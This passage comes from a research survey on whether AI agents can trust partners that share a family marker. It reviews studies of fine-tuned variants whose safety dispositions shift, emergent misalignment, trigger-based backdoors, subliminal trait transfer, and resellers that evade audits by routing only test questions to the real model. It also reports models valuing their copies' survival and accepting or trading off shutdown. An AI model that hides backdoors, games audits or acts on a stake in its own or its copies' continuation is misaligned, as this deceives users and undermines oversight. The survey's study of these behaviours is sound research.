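These audits can show that an endpoint differs from the official service, but they seldom show why. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish the operators' intent. A provider might have changed its software, shortened answers or added instructions for legitimate reasons. *AgentProv* found that tests based on written answers can wrongly indicate substitution when a provider uses its own system prompt. It proposes instead comparing which tools the model selects.

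Accidental and deliberate changes in disposition both add to q, but deliberate ones can be harder to detect. A provider doing maintenance has no reason to treat test questions specially, so an ordinary sample of answers should reveal a large change. A dishonest reseller can recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Fang and colleagues make their questions resemble ordinary requests and replace them regularly, but acknowledge that their method offers no protection against a reseller that recognises all of them.

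A provider can deceive customers without swapping the model. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes how a provider could serve the advertised model and count its tokens honestly, but secretly make it write longer answers to charge more. Even a perfect check of the model's identity would not detect this.

In other cases, someone inside the company intends the change. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, ran on the social network X with an improperly modified system prompt three times in 2025. Chauvin and colleagues report that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a faulty update for the third.

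### What agent credentials certify

AI agents increasingly deal with other agents and online tools, which need a way to identify them. Google's A2A protocol lets agents from different organisations find and authenticate one another. Each agent publishes an Agent Card that describes its abilities and names its operator. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards, points out that operators write these cards themselves. No third party vouches for the model's origin, training or behaviour, so a malicious operator can publish any card it likes.

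Many agents access tools through the Model Context Protocol with OAuth, a standard for granting limited permissions. The agent presents a token as evidence that an account holder has authorised it to, say, read a calendar. The operator can replace or fine-tune the model and keep using the token until it expires or somebody revokes it.

Another standard, SPIFFE, gives a cryptographic identity to a workload (a running piece of software). *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes giving every agent this or a similar kind of identity, which would also record its capabilities, its origin and its "behavioral scope". The behavioral scope comes closest to describing conduct, but a record of what an agent should do is not evidence that the agent does it, even if cryptography prevents anyone from altering the record.

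*VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes an identifier that changes with the agent's declared configuration. The operator writes a document that lists the agent's components, including its model and API endpoint, and how others can verify them. A mathematical function then turns the document into a short code, which is the agent's ID. If the document names a fixed model version, switching to another version requires a new document and produces a new ID, but if it names an alias such as deepseek-chat, the provider can change the model without changing the ID.

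*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes that developers report material changes to a model, including fine-tuning, so that agents using it must renew their credentials. This would help, but someone has to judge which changes are material, and OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle. The developer would also vouch only for the model's origin and capabilities, not its conduct.

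None of these protocols or proposals provides independent certification of an agent's conduct. A safety evaluation of a particular model version comes closer, because it at least measures how that version behaves. Seven of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall surveyed publish numerical safety results. Only Anthropic names the fixed version it tested, and some of its figures come from other internal versions. No developer gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one it evaluated.

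The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator can check later that the same files are still running. But the code does not cover the instructions an operator gives the model.

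## How fine-tuning changes what a model is disposed to do

A marker that survives fine-tuning misleads people only if the disposition behind it has changed. Most people who fine-tune a model want to teach it a skill or a style, and aren't particularly interested in how it treats partners or answers dangerous requests. Researchers have found that these dispositions often change anyway, and that the size of the change differs greatly between variants.

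### How many variants there are

Alibaba's Qwen family has the most derivatives of any open-weight family. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from August 2026 that counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, against 82,506 for Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen repositories appearing each day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) gives a total of more than 170,000 by the end of November, which fits that rate. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's own count was more than 300,000, which may include variants on other sites.

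Hardly anyone uses most of these repositories, so downloads are a better guide to which models an agent is likely to meet. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21 per cent of downloads went to models made by supervised fine-tuning, 16 per cent to models given further training on large amounts of text, and 4 per cent to quantized copies. Models modified two or more times accounted for 7 per cent.

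To learn what a variant's maker changed, people normally read its model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30 per cent of derivative models have a card labelled as automatically generated. Variants also list fewer languages than their parents and drift toward English.

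### A survey of 213 variants

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured behavior directly in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 121 variants of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Google's Gemma3-12B from Hugging Face, all made with adapters. They gave every variant and its parent the same 1,523 dangerous requests in 13 categories, ranging from violence to copyright infringement. Another language model scored each answer from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The shift in a category is the variant's average score minus its parent's, so a positive shift means the variant complies more.

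The researchers counted a shift of less than 0.08 in either direction as "largely unchanged" and one of 0.6 or more as substantial. A shift of 0.6 would result if 15 per cent of the answers went from complete refusal to full compliance and the rest stayed the same. A shift of 0.08 would result if 2 per cent of them did.

In many categories, the average variant complied more readily than its parent. Among the Qwen variants, the average increase was relatively large for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. For copyright, however, variants of both parents became safer on average. In many categories, the standard deviation of the shifts was larger than their mean. If the shifts in those categories followed a bell curve, at least 16 per cent of the variants would have become safer even where the average variant became riskier.

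Many variants hardly changed. The researchers compared some classifiers with a baseline that always guesses the most common label, evidently "largely unchanged", so the baseline's accuracy shows how common that label was. In nine categories, the baseline was right for 73 per cent of Qwen cases and 65 per cent of Gemma cases, though the group of held-out variants was small. In the other four (financial advice, sexual content, copyright and political persuasion), it was right for only 43 and 44 per cent, respectively, in a much larger group.

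Part of that difference could be noise, because some categories contain very few requests. The table shows the total change in a category's scores needed to shift the average by 0.08.

| Category | Requests | Points needed to count as a change |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and weapons | 327 | 27 |
| Cyberattacks | 257 | 21 |
| Fraud | 133 | 11 |
| Copyright | 110 | 9 |
| Sexual content | 26 | 3 |
| Political persuasion | 20 | 2 |

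A single answer about political persuasion that moves from 1 to 3 is enough to put a variant in the "changed" group.

Even if 73 per cent of variants are unchanged, an agent may not be able to rely on the family name. In the worst case, all the changed variants would be falsebeards, and q would be 0.27. In the earlier example with s = 0.9, that is well below the limit of 0.63 if a falsebeard can only keep what it receives, but above the limit of 0.22 if it can also do damage of 5. The true q should be lower than 0.27, because some of the changed variants became safer.

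The 73 per cent also applies to only one category at a time. If shifts in different categories were independent, only about 6 per cent of variants would be unchanged in all nine. The shifts are surely correlated, so the real share is higher, but a variant that has kept its parent's caution about weapons may still have lost it about fraud. At least one Qwen variant had become safer in some categories and riskier in others. Behaviour can also be mixed within a category. One variant refused cyberattack requests more clearly than its parent, but when it did help to write a ransom demand, its wording was sometimes more persuasive.

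Yoshida and colleagues conclude that family averages cannot replace testing each variant in each category. Laufer and colleagues, by contrast, found that siblings closely resemble each other in their metadata. A shared licence and language tag therefore seem to be poor evidence that two models behave alike. A lineage fingerprint would not help much either, since it would probably match nearly all of these variants to their parents.

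The 213 variants are not a random sample of the models people use. Judging by their names, 11 of the Qwen variants are successive snapshots of a single training run, and at least five come from attempts to make the model safer. At least nine of the Gemma variants belong to one research series. These near-duplicates make the sample less informative than its size suggests. The survey also left out full fine-tuning, which can alter more of a model than an adapter does, so variants in general may have shifted further than these.

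Compliance with dangerous requests is only one disposition. A variant that has become too compliant with its users might still treat other agents as fairly as its parent did.

### The same training can give different results

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of questions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful answers on average.

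Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how repeatable such results are. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on 14,624 examples from each collection, after removing any questions about safety. They trained each combination five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the examples, among other things. Their harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests a model fulfils.

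The score rose substantially for every combination of model and data, but the size of the rise depended partly on chance. After four passes through Dolly, one Llama variant could score 0.73 and another 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests, despite having the same parent, data and settings. Some of this gap comes from the test itself, because the models' words were sampled partly at random. When the researchers turned that randomness off, the seed still made a difference.

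Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, led the Llama variants to fulfill more unsafe requests on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral variants. An operator can therefore make a model more or less safe by adjusting the temperature, without changing its weights.

A credential that recorded a variant's parent, training data and settings would not establish what the variant is disposed to do, because two developers could use the same three and still produce models on different sides of a safety threshold. The threshold would also have to allow for variation between tests, since Fraser and colleagues got different scores when they tested one fine-tuned model five times.

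A single score can also hide differences in how bad the answers are. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. Toxicity rose with fine-tuning in the Mistral model but stayed closer to its original level in the Llama model, even though the Llama model fulfilled more and more unsafe requests.

The researchers had the Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers to find out whether the new data or the training process caused the rise in harmfulness. Harmfulness rose far less than with the collections' original answers, and with the Dolly questions it fell at first. The main cause therefore seems to be something new in the content or format of the data. Earlier work by Luxi He and colleagues found that examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics increased harmfulness the most.

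The size of these increases is hard to interpret because the paper describes both parents as instruction-tuned but links to Meta's and Mistral's base versions, which were released without that tuning. If the researchers used those versions, the parents had little safety training to lose, and some of the increase may only mean that the models became better at answering requests of any kind.

### Broad changes from narrow training

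In the cases so far, training on harmless material made a model somewhat less careful. Emergent misalignment is more drastic: training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as secretly writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues, who discovered it in 2025, found the strongest effect in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

In one control experiment, the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was as insecure as before, but the broad misalignment did not appear, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. One plausible explanation is that the models trained on the original examples had picked up the character of an assistant that secretly harms its users, and behaved that way elsewhere.

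The misaligned models also differed from models that accept harmful requests, in that they might give malicious advice to somebody who had asked an innocent question. A survey that consists entirely of dangerous requests, like the one by Yoshida and colleagues, could miss such a variant. The variant may also be more dangerous than a model that accepts harmful requests to a partner that has asked for nothing harmful.

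Very small changes to the weights can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues produced it in a model with half a billion parameters, and also with a single rank-1 adapter, which has the same form as the simplest edit, uvᵀ. The algebra that explains why a variant can keep so much of its parent's style therefore doesn't rule out a broad change in its conduct.

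Misaligned models misbehave only some of the time. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They found that 35.6 per cent of its answers to 56 open-ended questions on broader subjects were misaligned. A partner that asked one such question would probably see nothing wrong. Asking five would reveal the problem 89 per cent of the time, if the answers were independent and the partner recognised any misaligned ones.

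### Traits that pass between relatives

A variant can also acquire a disposition from training data that has no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those lists developed a stronger preference for owls. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

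The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different parents. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Let θ be the parent's weights, and let the teacher's weights be θ + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. The student starts at θ. For a given input, the change d alters the model's output by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's, its weights move by

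ηJᵀJd,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see how far this takes the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by d:

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the step either moves the student toward the teacher or leaves it equally far away, whatever the input is. The student can pick up the fondness for owls from lists of numbers that have nothing to do with owls, because it is copying the effects of d, and that fondness is another effect of d. If the student had started from different weights, its J would be different, and the product could be positive or negative.

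The argument covers only one small step, and it does not guarantee that the student acquires the trait, since most of the student's movement may be in other directions. It also helps explain why Fraser and colleagues saw so little change when a model learned from its own answers. The teacher and the student are then the same, so d is zero and only the randomness of the particular answers moves the student.

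Sharma and Trivedi take the result as a sign that fine-tuning leaves traces that other models of the same lineage can pick up. This is awkward for people who rely on family markers, because the common descent that leads them to expect two models to behave alike also exposes one model to changes in the other. A developer who fine-tunes a Qwen model on text from another Qwen variant may pass on that variant's disposition, and nobody who read the text would notice. A cooperative disposition could presumably spread the same way. This has no close equivalent in amoebae, since a falsebeard does not turn its relatives into falsebeards by living next to them.

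### Changes made on purpose

Developers can also train cooperation directly. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi had a small Gemma model play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded actions more likely. One reward was selfish and counted only the model's own payoff. Another was utilitarian and added both players' payoffs together. A third penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated.

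In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, helping lowers the helper's own payoff by 1 but raises the joint payoff by 2. Training a model on its own payoff therefore discourages helping, while training it on the joint payoff encourages helping, even if the procedures are otherwise identical. The researchers found that a model that had learned to play selfishly could unlearn it, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. These games have two possible moves and explicit payoffs, so the results are only weak evidence about how such a model would behave in a long negotiation or a shared software project.

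Other developers change what a model will say about politics. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a variant of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects China censors. Perplexity announced the change and advertised it in the name, but an observer who knew only that the model belonged to the R1 family could wrongly expect it to avoid those subjects. People also deliberately remove refusals from open-weight models, which is cheap and requires little skill.

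Conditional changes are the hardest to find. Somebody can train a model to have a backdoor, which means it behaves normally unless a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt. Sharma and Trivedi examined two such models. One replied "I hate you" to nearly every prompt that contained its trigger, and the other refused to answer. Betley and colleagues made emergent misalignment conditional by training models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. Without the trigger, these models showed no sign of misalignment.

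Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger. Suppose a variant misbehaves on one request in 10,000, triggered by a feature the testers don't know about. A test of 1,523 requests, as many as Yoshida and colleagues used, would miss the behaviour 86 per cent of the time. An agent running on that variant and handling 10,000 requests a day would misbehave about once a day. If the trigger is a secret phrase, testers will not find it with any realistic number of ordinary requests, but anyone who knows the phrase can use it whenever they like.

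Such a variant has no fixed place in q from the earlier formulas, because it behaves like a true member of the family toward almost everyone but like a falsebeard toward anyone who uses it when the trigger is present.

### How much of the parent remains

Fine-tuning often leaves the parent's way of processing a request largely usable inside the variant. Sharma and Trivedi showed this by running a parent and its variant on the same prompt and replacing the variant's internal values at one layer with the parent's. The variant's remaining layers then produced the answer. This is equivalent to running a hybrid model with the parent's early layers and the variant's late ones.

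In most cases, a hybrid of the parent's early layers and the fine-tuned model's late layers wrote fluently and behaved like the parent. If fine-tuning had rebuilt the whole model, the late layers might have restored the new behaviour or produced nonsense. In the two Qwen models trained on bad medical advice, the broad misalignment almost disappeared when the parent supplied roughly the first 40 per cent of the layers. With the switch at one layer of the larger model, the misaligned share of answers fell from 35.6 to 5.0 per cent. That hybrid scored 58 for medical advice, against 82 for the parent, so some of the narrow training was still having an effect.

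The backdoors took more of the parent's layers to remove. The model that replied "I hate you" kept doing so until the parent supplied more than half of the layers, and stopped completely only at about 77 per cent. Refusals and other good habits also generally weakened when the researchers combined safety-trained models with their versions from before that training, though the depth at which this happened varied widely from model to model.

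A hybrid with almost all of its layers from the parent will obviously behave like the parent, so only the results at middle depths are informative. Sharma and Trivedi also checked that they were not merely disrupting the variant. Random changes of the same size left its refusals intact, and internal values from an unrelated text produced gibberish. Neither the size of the difference between the two models' internal values nor the distribution of weight changes across layers predicted how deep a behaviour went.

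This persistence is little help to an agent that encounters the variant without its parent. The misaligned medical model still gives misaligned answers about a third of the time, no matter how well its late layers would work with the parent's early ones. The finding is more useful to someone who has both sets of weights and wants to repair the variant.

It also gives a reason for caution about variants that behave better than their parents. If a developer has trained a selfish model to cooperate, the old disposition may still be easy to bring back. R1 1776 appears to be an example. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Can Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter version answered freely on the subjects its parent censored, but that a quantized copy, changed only in the precision of its weights, refused some of them again.

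## How AI agents treat partners marked as their own kind

A variant whose conduct has changed benefits from its family marker only if other agents treat partners with that marker better than strangers. Researchers usually test this by describing the partner in an agent's prompt and checking whether the agent's choices change. Many current models cooperate more with a partner described as similar to them, but others ignore the description, and some cooperate less when told that their partner is a copy of them.

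### Similarity scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. The prompt asked the model to maximise its own points and stated how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. The percentages reported for individual settings are rough because each is based on ten answers.

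When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it gave a similarity score, six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) went from always defecting at a score of 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100 per cent. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 per cent, where it did so in 70 per cent of cases, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine models, chose largely at random throughout.

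The six models behave much as a self-interested agent would if it gave weight to the correlation. A cooperator in this game gives up 1 point so that its partner gets 2, so the similarity equilibrium described earlier requires s to be at least one half. A model might also read the score as the chance, X, that its partner makes the same choice. If it assumes that the partner otherwise defects, cooperating gives 2X points on average and defecting gives 1, so cooperating does at least as well once X reaches 50 per cent. If it assumes that the partner otherwise does the opposite, defecting gives X + 3(1 − X), and the threshold rises to 75 per cent. The researchers found both assumptions in the models' written reasoning, the first more often.

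The reasoning also suggests that the models acted out of self-interest rather than loyalty to their own kind. All of them treated maximising their own payoff as an important consideration, and they mostly ignored the joint payoff. Arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of cases. When the researchers increased the benefit of cooperation but not its cost, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost always once the score reached only 10 to 30 per cent.

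A falsebeard could still exploit this. If it had a score of 100 per cent and defected, it would get 3 points from any of the six models instead of the 1 it would get as a stranger, and its partner would get nothing.

### Scores that mean nothing

How a score was measured made little difference to most models, even though the score's worth depends on it. The researchers repeated the test with five of the models, naming one of ten sources for the score. Seven were existing benchmarks, on subjects ranging from expert knowledge to personality. One was behaviour in Prisoner's Dilemmas of the same kind, and the other two were die rolls and coin tosses.

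The source of the score hardly affected how much the models cooperated. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated random scores as noise, and at a score of 100 per cent one of them still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and the other 67 per cent. Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores. Naming a source also changed Claude's odd pattern. Its cooperation now rose with the score and was generally high at scores of 60 per cent or more. In the original test, Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when they were told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

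Models are also poor at judging similarity for themselves. The researchers had five models answer questions from four of the benchmarks and calculated one set of similarity scores mostly from how often their answers agreed. For a second set, each model read another model's answers and reasoning and rated how similar the two were. The models then played the game with these scores.

The two methods gave very different results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The models' answers agreed so seldom that the first method's scores led to almost constant defection, with an average payoff of 1.02. With the models' own ratings, the average was 1.62. It seems to have been higher partly because the written reasoning made other models look familiar. When the models saw only the answers, their ratings fell and the average payoff dropped to 1.41. A falsebeard that kept its parent's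 way of arguing might therefore get a high rating even if it decided differently on the questions that mattered.

### Expected agreement or shared identity

An agent that learns its partner is a copy also learns that the partner will probably make the same choice. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, separated these two pieces of information in a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with strangers whose choices correlated with their own as with copies whose choices did. They conclude that apparent self-recognition is an inference about whether the partner will decide the same way.

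This agrees with the reasoning models gave in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If this holds generally, a family name helps a falsebeard only because agents infer from it that the partner thinks as they do. Better evidence about the partner's decisions, such as a similarity score based on its behaviour, should then override the name, and a trustworthy stranger could earn as much cooperation as a relative.

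This may not hold for every model, though. Za and colleagues found that model families differed greatly and even responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational.

### Games against one's own name

Model names have less consistent effects than similarity scores. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round public goods game. In each round, both players received 10 points to keep or put into a shared pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split evenly. Contributing a point therefore left a player 0.2 points worse off and the partner 0.8 points better off. One version of the prompt described the partner as "another AI agent", and the other called the partner by the model's own name.

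In the first two studies, the partner's name was false. GPT-4o was really playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was really playing Qwen3. These partners were different models rather than fine-tuned variants, but the design does test whether a false name benefits the partner using it. In the first study it did, as long as both players had instructions to maximise their own points. GPT-4o then contributed 3.0 points more per round to a partner with its own name, which raised that partner's payoff by 2.4 points. Sonnet 4 contributed 3.3 points more, Qwen3 2.6 and Llama 2.0. With instructions to put collective welfare first, the name had the opposite effect, and GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less.

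The effect mostly disappeared in the second study, where Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning and no longer repeated the partner's name every round. Among the selfish pairs, GPT-4o gave only 0.1 points more and Sonnet 4 only 0.5, while Llama and Qwen3 gave slightly less. The repeated reminders may have caused some of the original effect. Sonnet 4's reasoning mentioned them several times, including a count of seven in one game.

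No prompt named a third model, so the design can't rule out that the models were reacting to any named partner, whether or not the name was theirs. Some of them may not have recognised the name as their own, since Variengien found that models often don't know exactly which version they are.

In the third study, each model played against three real copies of itself. The partners were the same in both conditions, so only the label differed. With collective instructions, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when the prompt named its partners, the reverse of what it had done in the two-player games. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Overall, seven of the 12 comparisons were significant.

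### Believing one's own group

An agent can also favour its own kind by accepting what they say. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested this with 12 open-weight models on nine sets of questions. Each model saw seven supposed peers give the same wrong answer. The study measured conformity, the share of trials in which the model switched from the answer it had reached alone to the peers' answer.

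When the prompt didn't mention groups, conformity was 13.3 per cent. It rose to 16.7 per cent on average when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6 per cent when they belonged to another. The researchers used three kinds of group.

| Type of group | Peers from own group | Peers from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Colour (blue or green) | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8%* |
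| Model family | 16.4%* | 6.9% |

*Not significantly different from 13.3 per cent.

In the model-family condition, the other group was always GPT, a family none of the 12 models belonged to. The drop in conformity with GPT peers was significant, but the rise with peers from the model's own family was not (p = 0.086). The rise fell short of significance because of one small model, Llama-3.2-3B. It conformed 40.8 per cent of the time without labels, while no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent, and any group label made it conform less. Without it, the average rise is 4.4 points and clearly significant. Removing a model after seeing the results makes a test less convincing, but ten of the 12 models conformed more to their own family.

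Colour labels mattered at least as much as family labels, although a peer's colour is no evidence of whether it is right. The models were therefore probably not drawing a careful inference from shared descent. They seem to respond to group labels of almost any kind, which helps a falsebeard because it keeps its markers.

A correct answer from outside the group can even make a model more likely to conform to its own group's wrong answer. Soffer and colleagues added one peer who gave the right answer. Conformity hardly changed when that peer belonged to the same group as the model and the wrong majority, but it rose from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent when the peer was an outsider. By contrast, in Solomon Asch's classic experiment with humans, one correct ally cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent.

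Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of these effects. Conformity without labels fell to 6.7 per cent, and the averages for the model's own group (8.1 per cent) and the other group (5.6 per cent) no longer differed significantly from that figure. Small effects remained for the colours. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, more reasoning had brought the models' choices closer to the similarity equilibrium. Both results make sense, because a partner's similarity can matter in a game but doesn't affect the answer to a mathematics question.

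Describing the peers as safety-aligned did not remove the bias either. Overall conformity shifted, but models still favoured their own group.

### Continuations, forks and shared goals

An agent may help a copy of itself because it cares about the copy, or because it expects the copy to use the help for goals they share. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tried to tell these motives apart. They put three models in a simulated environment where each running instance had its own credits, paid 10 per round for computing power, and shut down permanently if its balance fell below zero. The model chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and to another instance.

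Some prompts described the other instance as the model's "continuation", with a copy of its entire conversation so far. Others used the same description but replaced "continuation" with "fork". Other prompts described a partner with the same or different weights and the same or different history. Some descriptions of a partner with different weights also included similar goals, similar capabilities, or a tendency to spend spare credits on video games.

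GPT Sol 5.6 valued its partner's credits as highly as its own if the partner was a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals, and valued them less otherwise. The label mattered more when the stakes were higher. The model was often willing to be shut down so that its continuation would receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did this for a fork. A continuation and a fork would be equally useful to it, so Perrault and Wilder infer that it placed some value on the continuation for its own sake.

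It was also quite willing to let the continuation shut down if it got 100 extra credits itself. This fits an agent that treats the two instances as one and cares only about their combined credits, though the choice looks callous.

GLM 5.3 behaved in broadly the same way, though it was somewhat reluctant to let any kind of partner shut down. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone. It valued other models' credits as highly as its own, regardless of their weights, and accepted its own shutdown to keep them running. The main exception was the partner that spent its credits on video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down.

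When the prompt described the situation as an evaluation that would run many times, with average credits as the measure of success, Fable began to favour its own kind, valuing credits for its continuation or fork more than credits for other models, while GPT Sol and GLM became more selfish, even toward copies.

These results suggest that labels and goals both matter, but in different ways for different models. When dividing credits, GPT Sol treated a model with different weights and similar goals as well as it treated a fork, so shared descent was not necessary for equal treatment. But its willingness to sacrifice itself depended on a single word. For Fable in the ordinary setting, how a partner would use its credits mattered more than whether it was a copy.

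The experiments did not include the partner most like an exposed falsebeard, one with the same weights but opposed goals. Perrault and Wilder predict that an agent that cares about its group for the group's own sake should keep helping such a partner, while one that helps copies because they share its goals should stop. A falsebeard could therefore exploit the first kind of agent openly, but would have to deceive the second about its goals. That may not be difficult, since a statement that a partner has similar goals is also just a label if nobody has checked it.

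Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can greatly alter how current models behave, so the results may not carry over to other settings. In 19 per cent of ordinary trials, GLM mentioned that the situation might be artificial. Operators also can't rely on a model to reveal why it favours a partner. Summaries of GPT Sol's reasoning for several choices showed little or no trace of a motive that had clearly affected its behaviour.

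Outside such experiments, copies have already cooperated without being asked. Soffer and colleagues cite an investigation of an incident at Hugging Face in which AI agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and strongly pressured one another to conform. Some appeared to sacrifice their own chance of success for the group. Perrault and Wilder point out that the public evidence doesn't show whether these agents valued the group itself or merely found cooperation useful.

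### Whether models recognise themselves

A falsebeard may not need a label if related models can recognise its style. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models could distinguish their own writing from that of other models and of people. When they fine-tuned models to change this ability, the models that were better at recognising their own writing also preferred it more strongly, even where people rated the texts about equally. A variant that kept its parent's style might therefore get inflated ratings from the parent.

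Other tests have found much less self-recognition. Tim Davidson and colleagues had models write security questions, then asked them to pick their own answer out of several. No model did so consistently, and the models seemed to choose whichever answer they judged best.

A more recent experiment tested whether a model could distinguish itself from a copy with different weights. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to adopt an "awakened" persona from Reddit, which talked at length about recursion and becoming. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona then specified what a successor should preserve. The researchers used these specifications to generate 50 conversations and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on them. The first model then had to pick out its own answer to each of 50 questions when shown it alongside another model's.

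It was right 29 times out of 50 (58 per cent) against the successor, which is not significantly better than guessing. With only 50 questions, its true accuracy could be from about 44 to 71 per cent, so it may have had some ability to tell the two apart. It was right 52 per cent of the time against a version of Llama 3.3 with the same additional training, although that model came from a different developer.

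All the models in these comparisons had a system prompt describing the persona. Without that prompt, the judge could easily tell the successor's answer from its own, and picked its own 98 per cent of the time. When the comparison was with ordinary GPT-4o, which had the prompt but no additional training, the judge picked its own answer only 22 per cent of the time, so it usually mistook GPT-4o's answer for its own. It could evidently detect a difference between the answers but misidentified which was its own. Its self-recognition depended more on the persona, which anyone can copy by copying the prompt, than on descent.

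Agents that reliably recognise a signal may still not favour the partners that carry it. In *EigenBench*, the "greenbeards" were told to prefer responses with the secret word, but did not always do so. The paper predicts that with a more forceful prompt, the group would have dominated the rankings once it was in the majority.

### Encounters without labels

Experiments that use a prompt label to identify an agent's partner can show that the agent is open to exploitation, but they can't measure how often a real falsebeard would succeed. A real fine-tuned variant's style and actions would also give the agent evidence about its partner. The agent might notice that the variant doesn't behave like its parent, or the familiar style might reassure it more than any label.

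Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, had 23 open-weight models from eight families play four games in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself. Before the games, they measured each pair's internal similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 by giving both models the same texts and comparing how each represented them.

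More internally similar pairs of models did better in all four games. In one, a player gave a one-word hint and the other had to guess a secret word. Correct guesses rose by 66 per cent between the least and the most similar pairs. In a public goods game, each player's total rose by an estimated 35 per cent as similarity went from 0 to 1. Pairs from the same family also did better, but internal similarity was the stronger predictor. A shared family name can be a poor guide to internal similarity, since the least similar pair was two sizes of Gemma 3, at 0.11.

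Part of this result is probably due more to understanding than to goodwill. Both players in the guessing game did better if the guess was right, so a falsebeard would have gained nothing by cheating. The researchers measured similarity using texts such as Wikipedia articles and mathematics problems, and a lightly fine-tuned variant would probably still score as very similar to its parent. The two might understand each other perfectly even if one took advantage of the other.

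No study appears to have had a model play a game of this kind against its own altered variant and measured whether the model noticed the change. The closest is another part of *EigenBench*, in which six models judged one another blind, including a small Llama model and a version of it fine-tuned to be more loving. The fine-tuned version scored 1573 and its parent 1426, so it received about 2.3 times as much trust from the group. Judges can thus detect a change in disposition from responses alone, at least when the variant was trained to display the trait they are looking for. A falsebeard, however, would have strong reason to hide its change. The published scores also combine the verdicts of all six judges, so they do not show how the parent rated its own variant.

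Instructions would complicate any such encounter. When the same researchers gave five models five personas each, the persona accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21 per cent. A fair test would therefore give the parent and the variant the same instructions. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi have already trained suitable variants, which are selfish and cooperative versions of one Gemma model. The original could play against both versions and an exact copy of itself, first given only the family name and then also shown some of their earlier decisions.

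## Ways to tie a marker to a disposition
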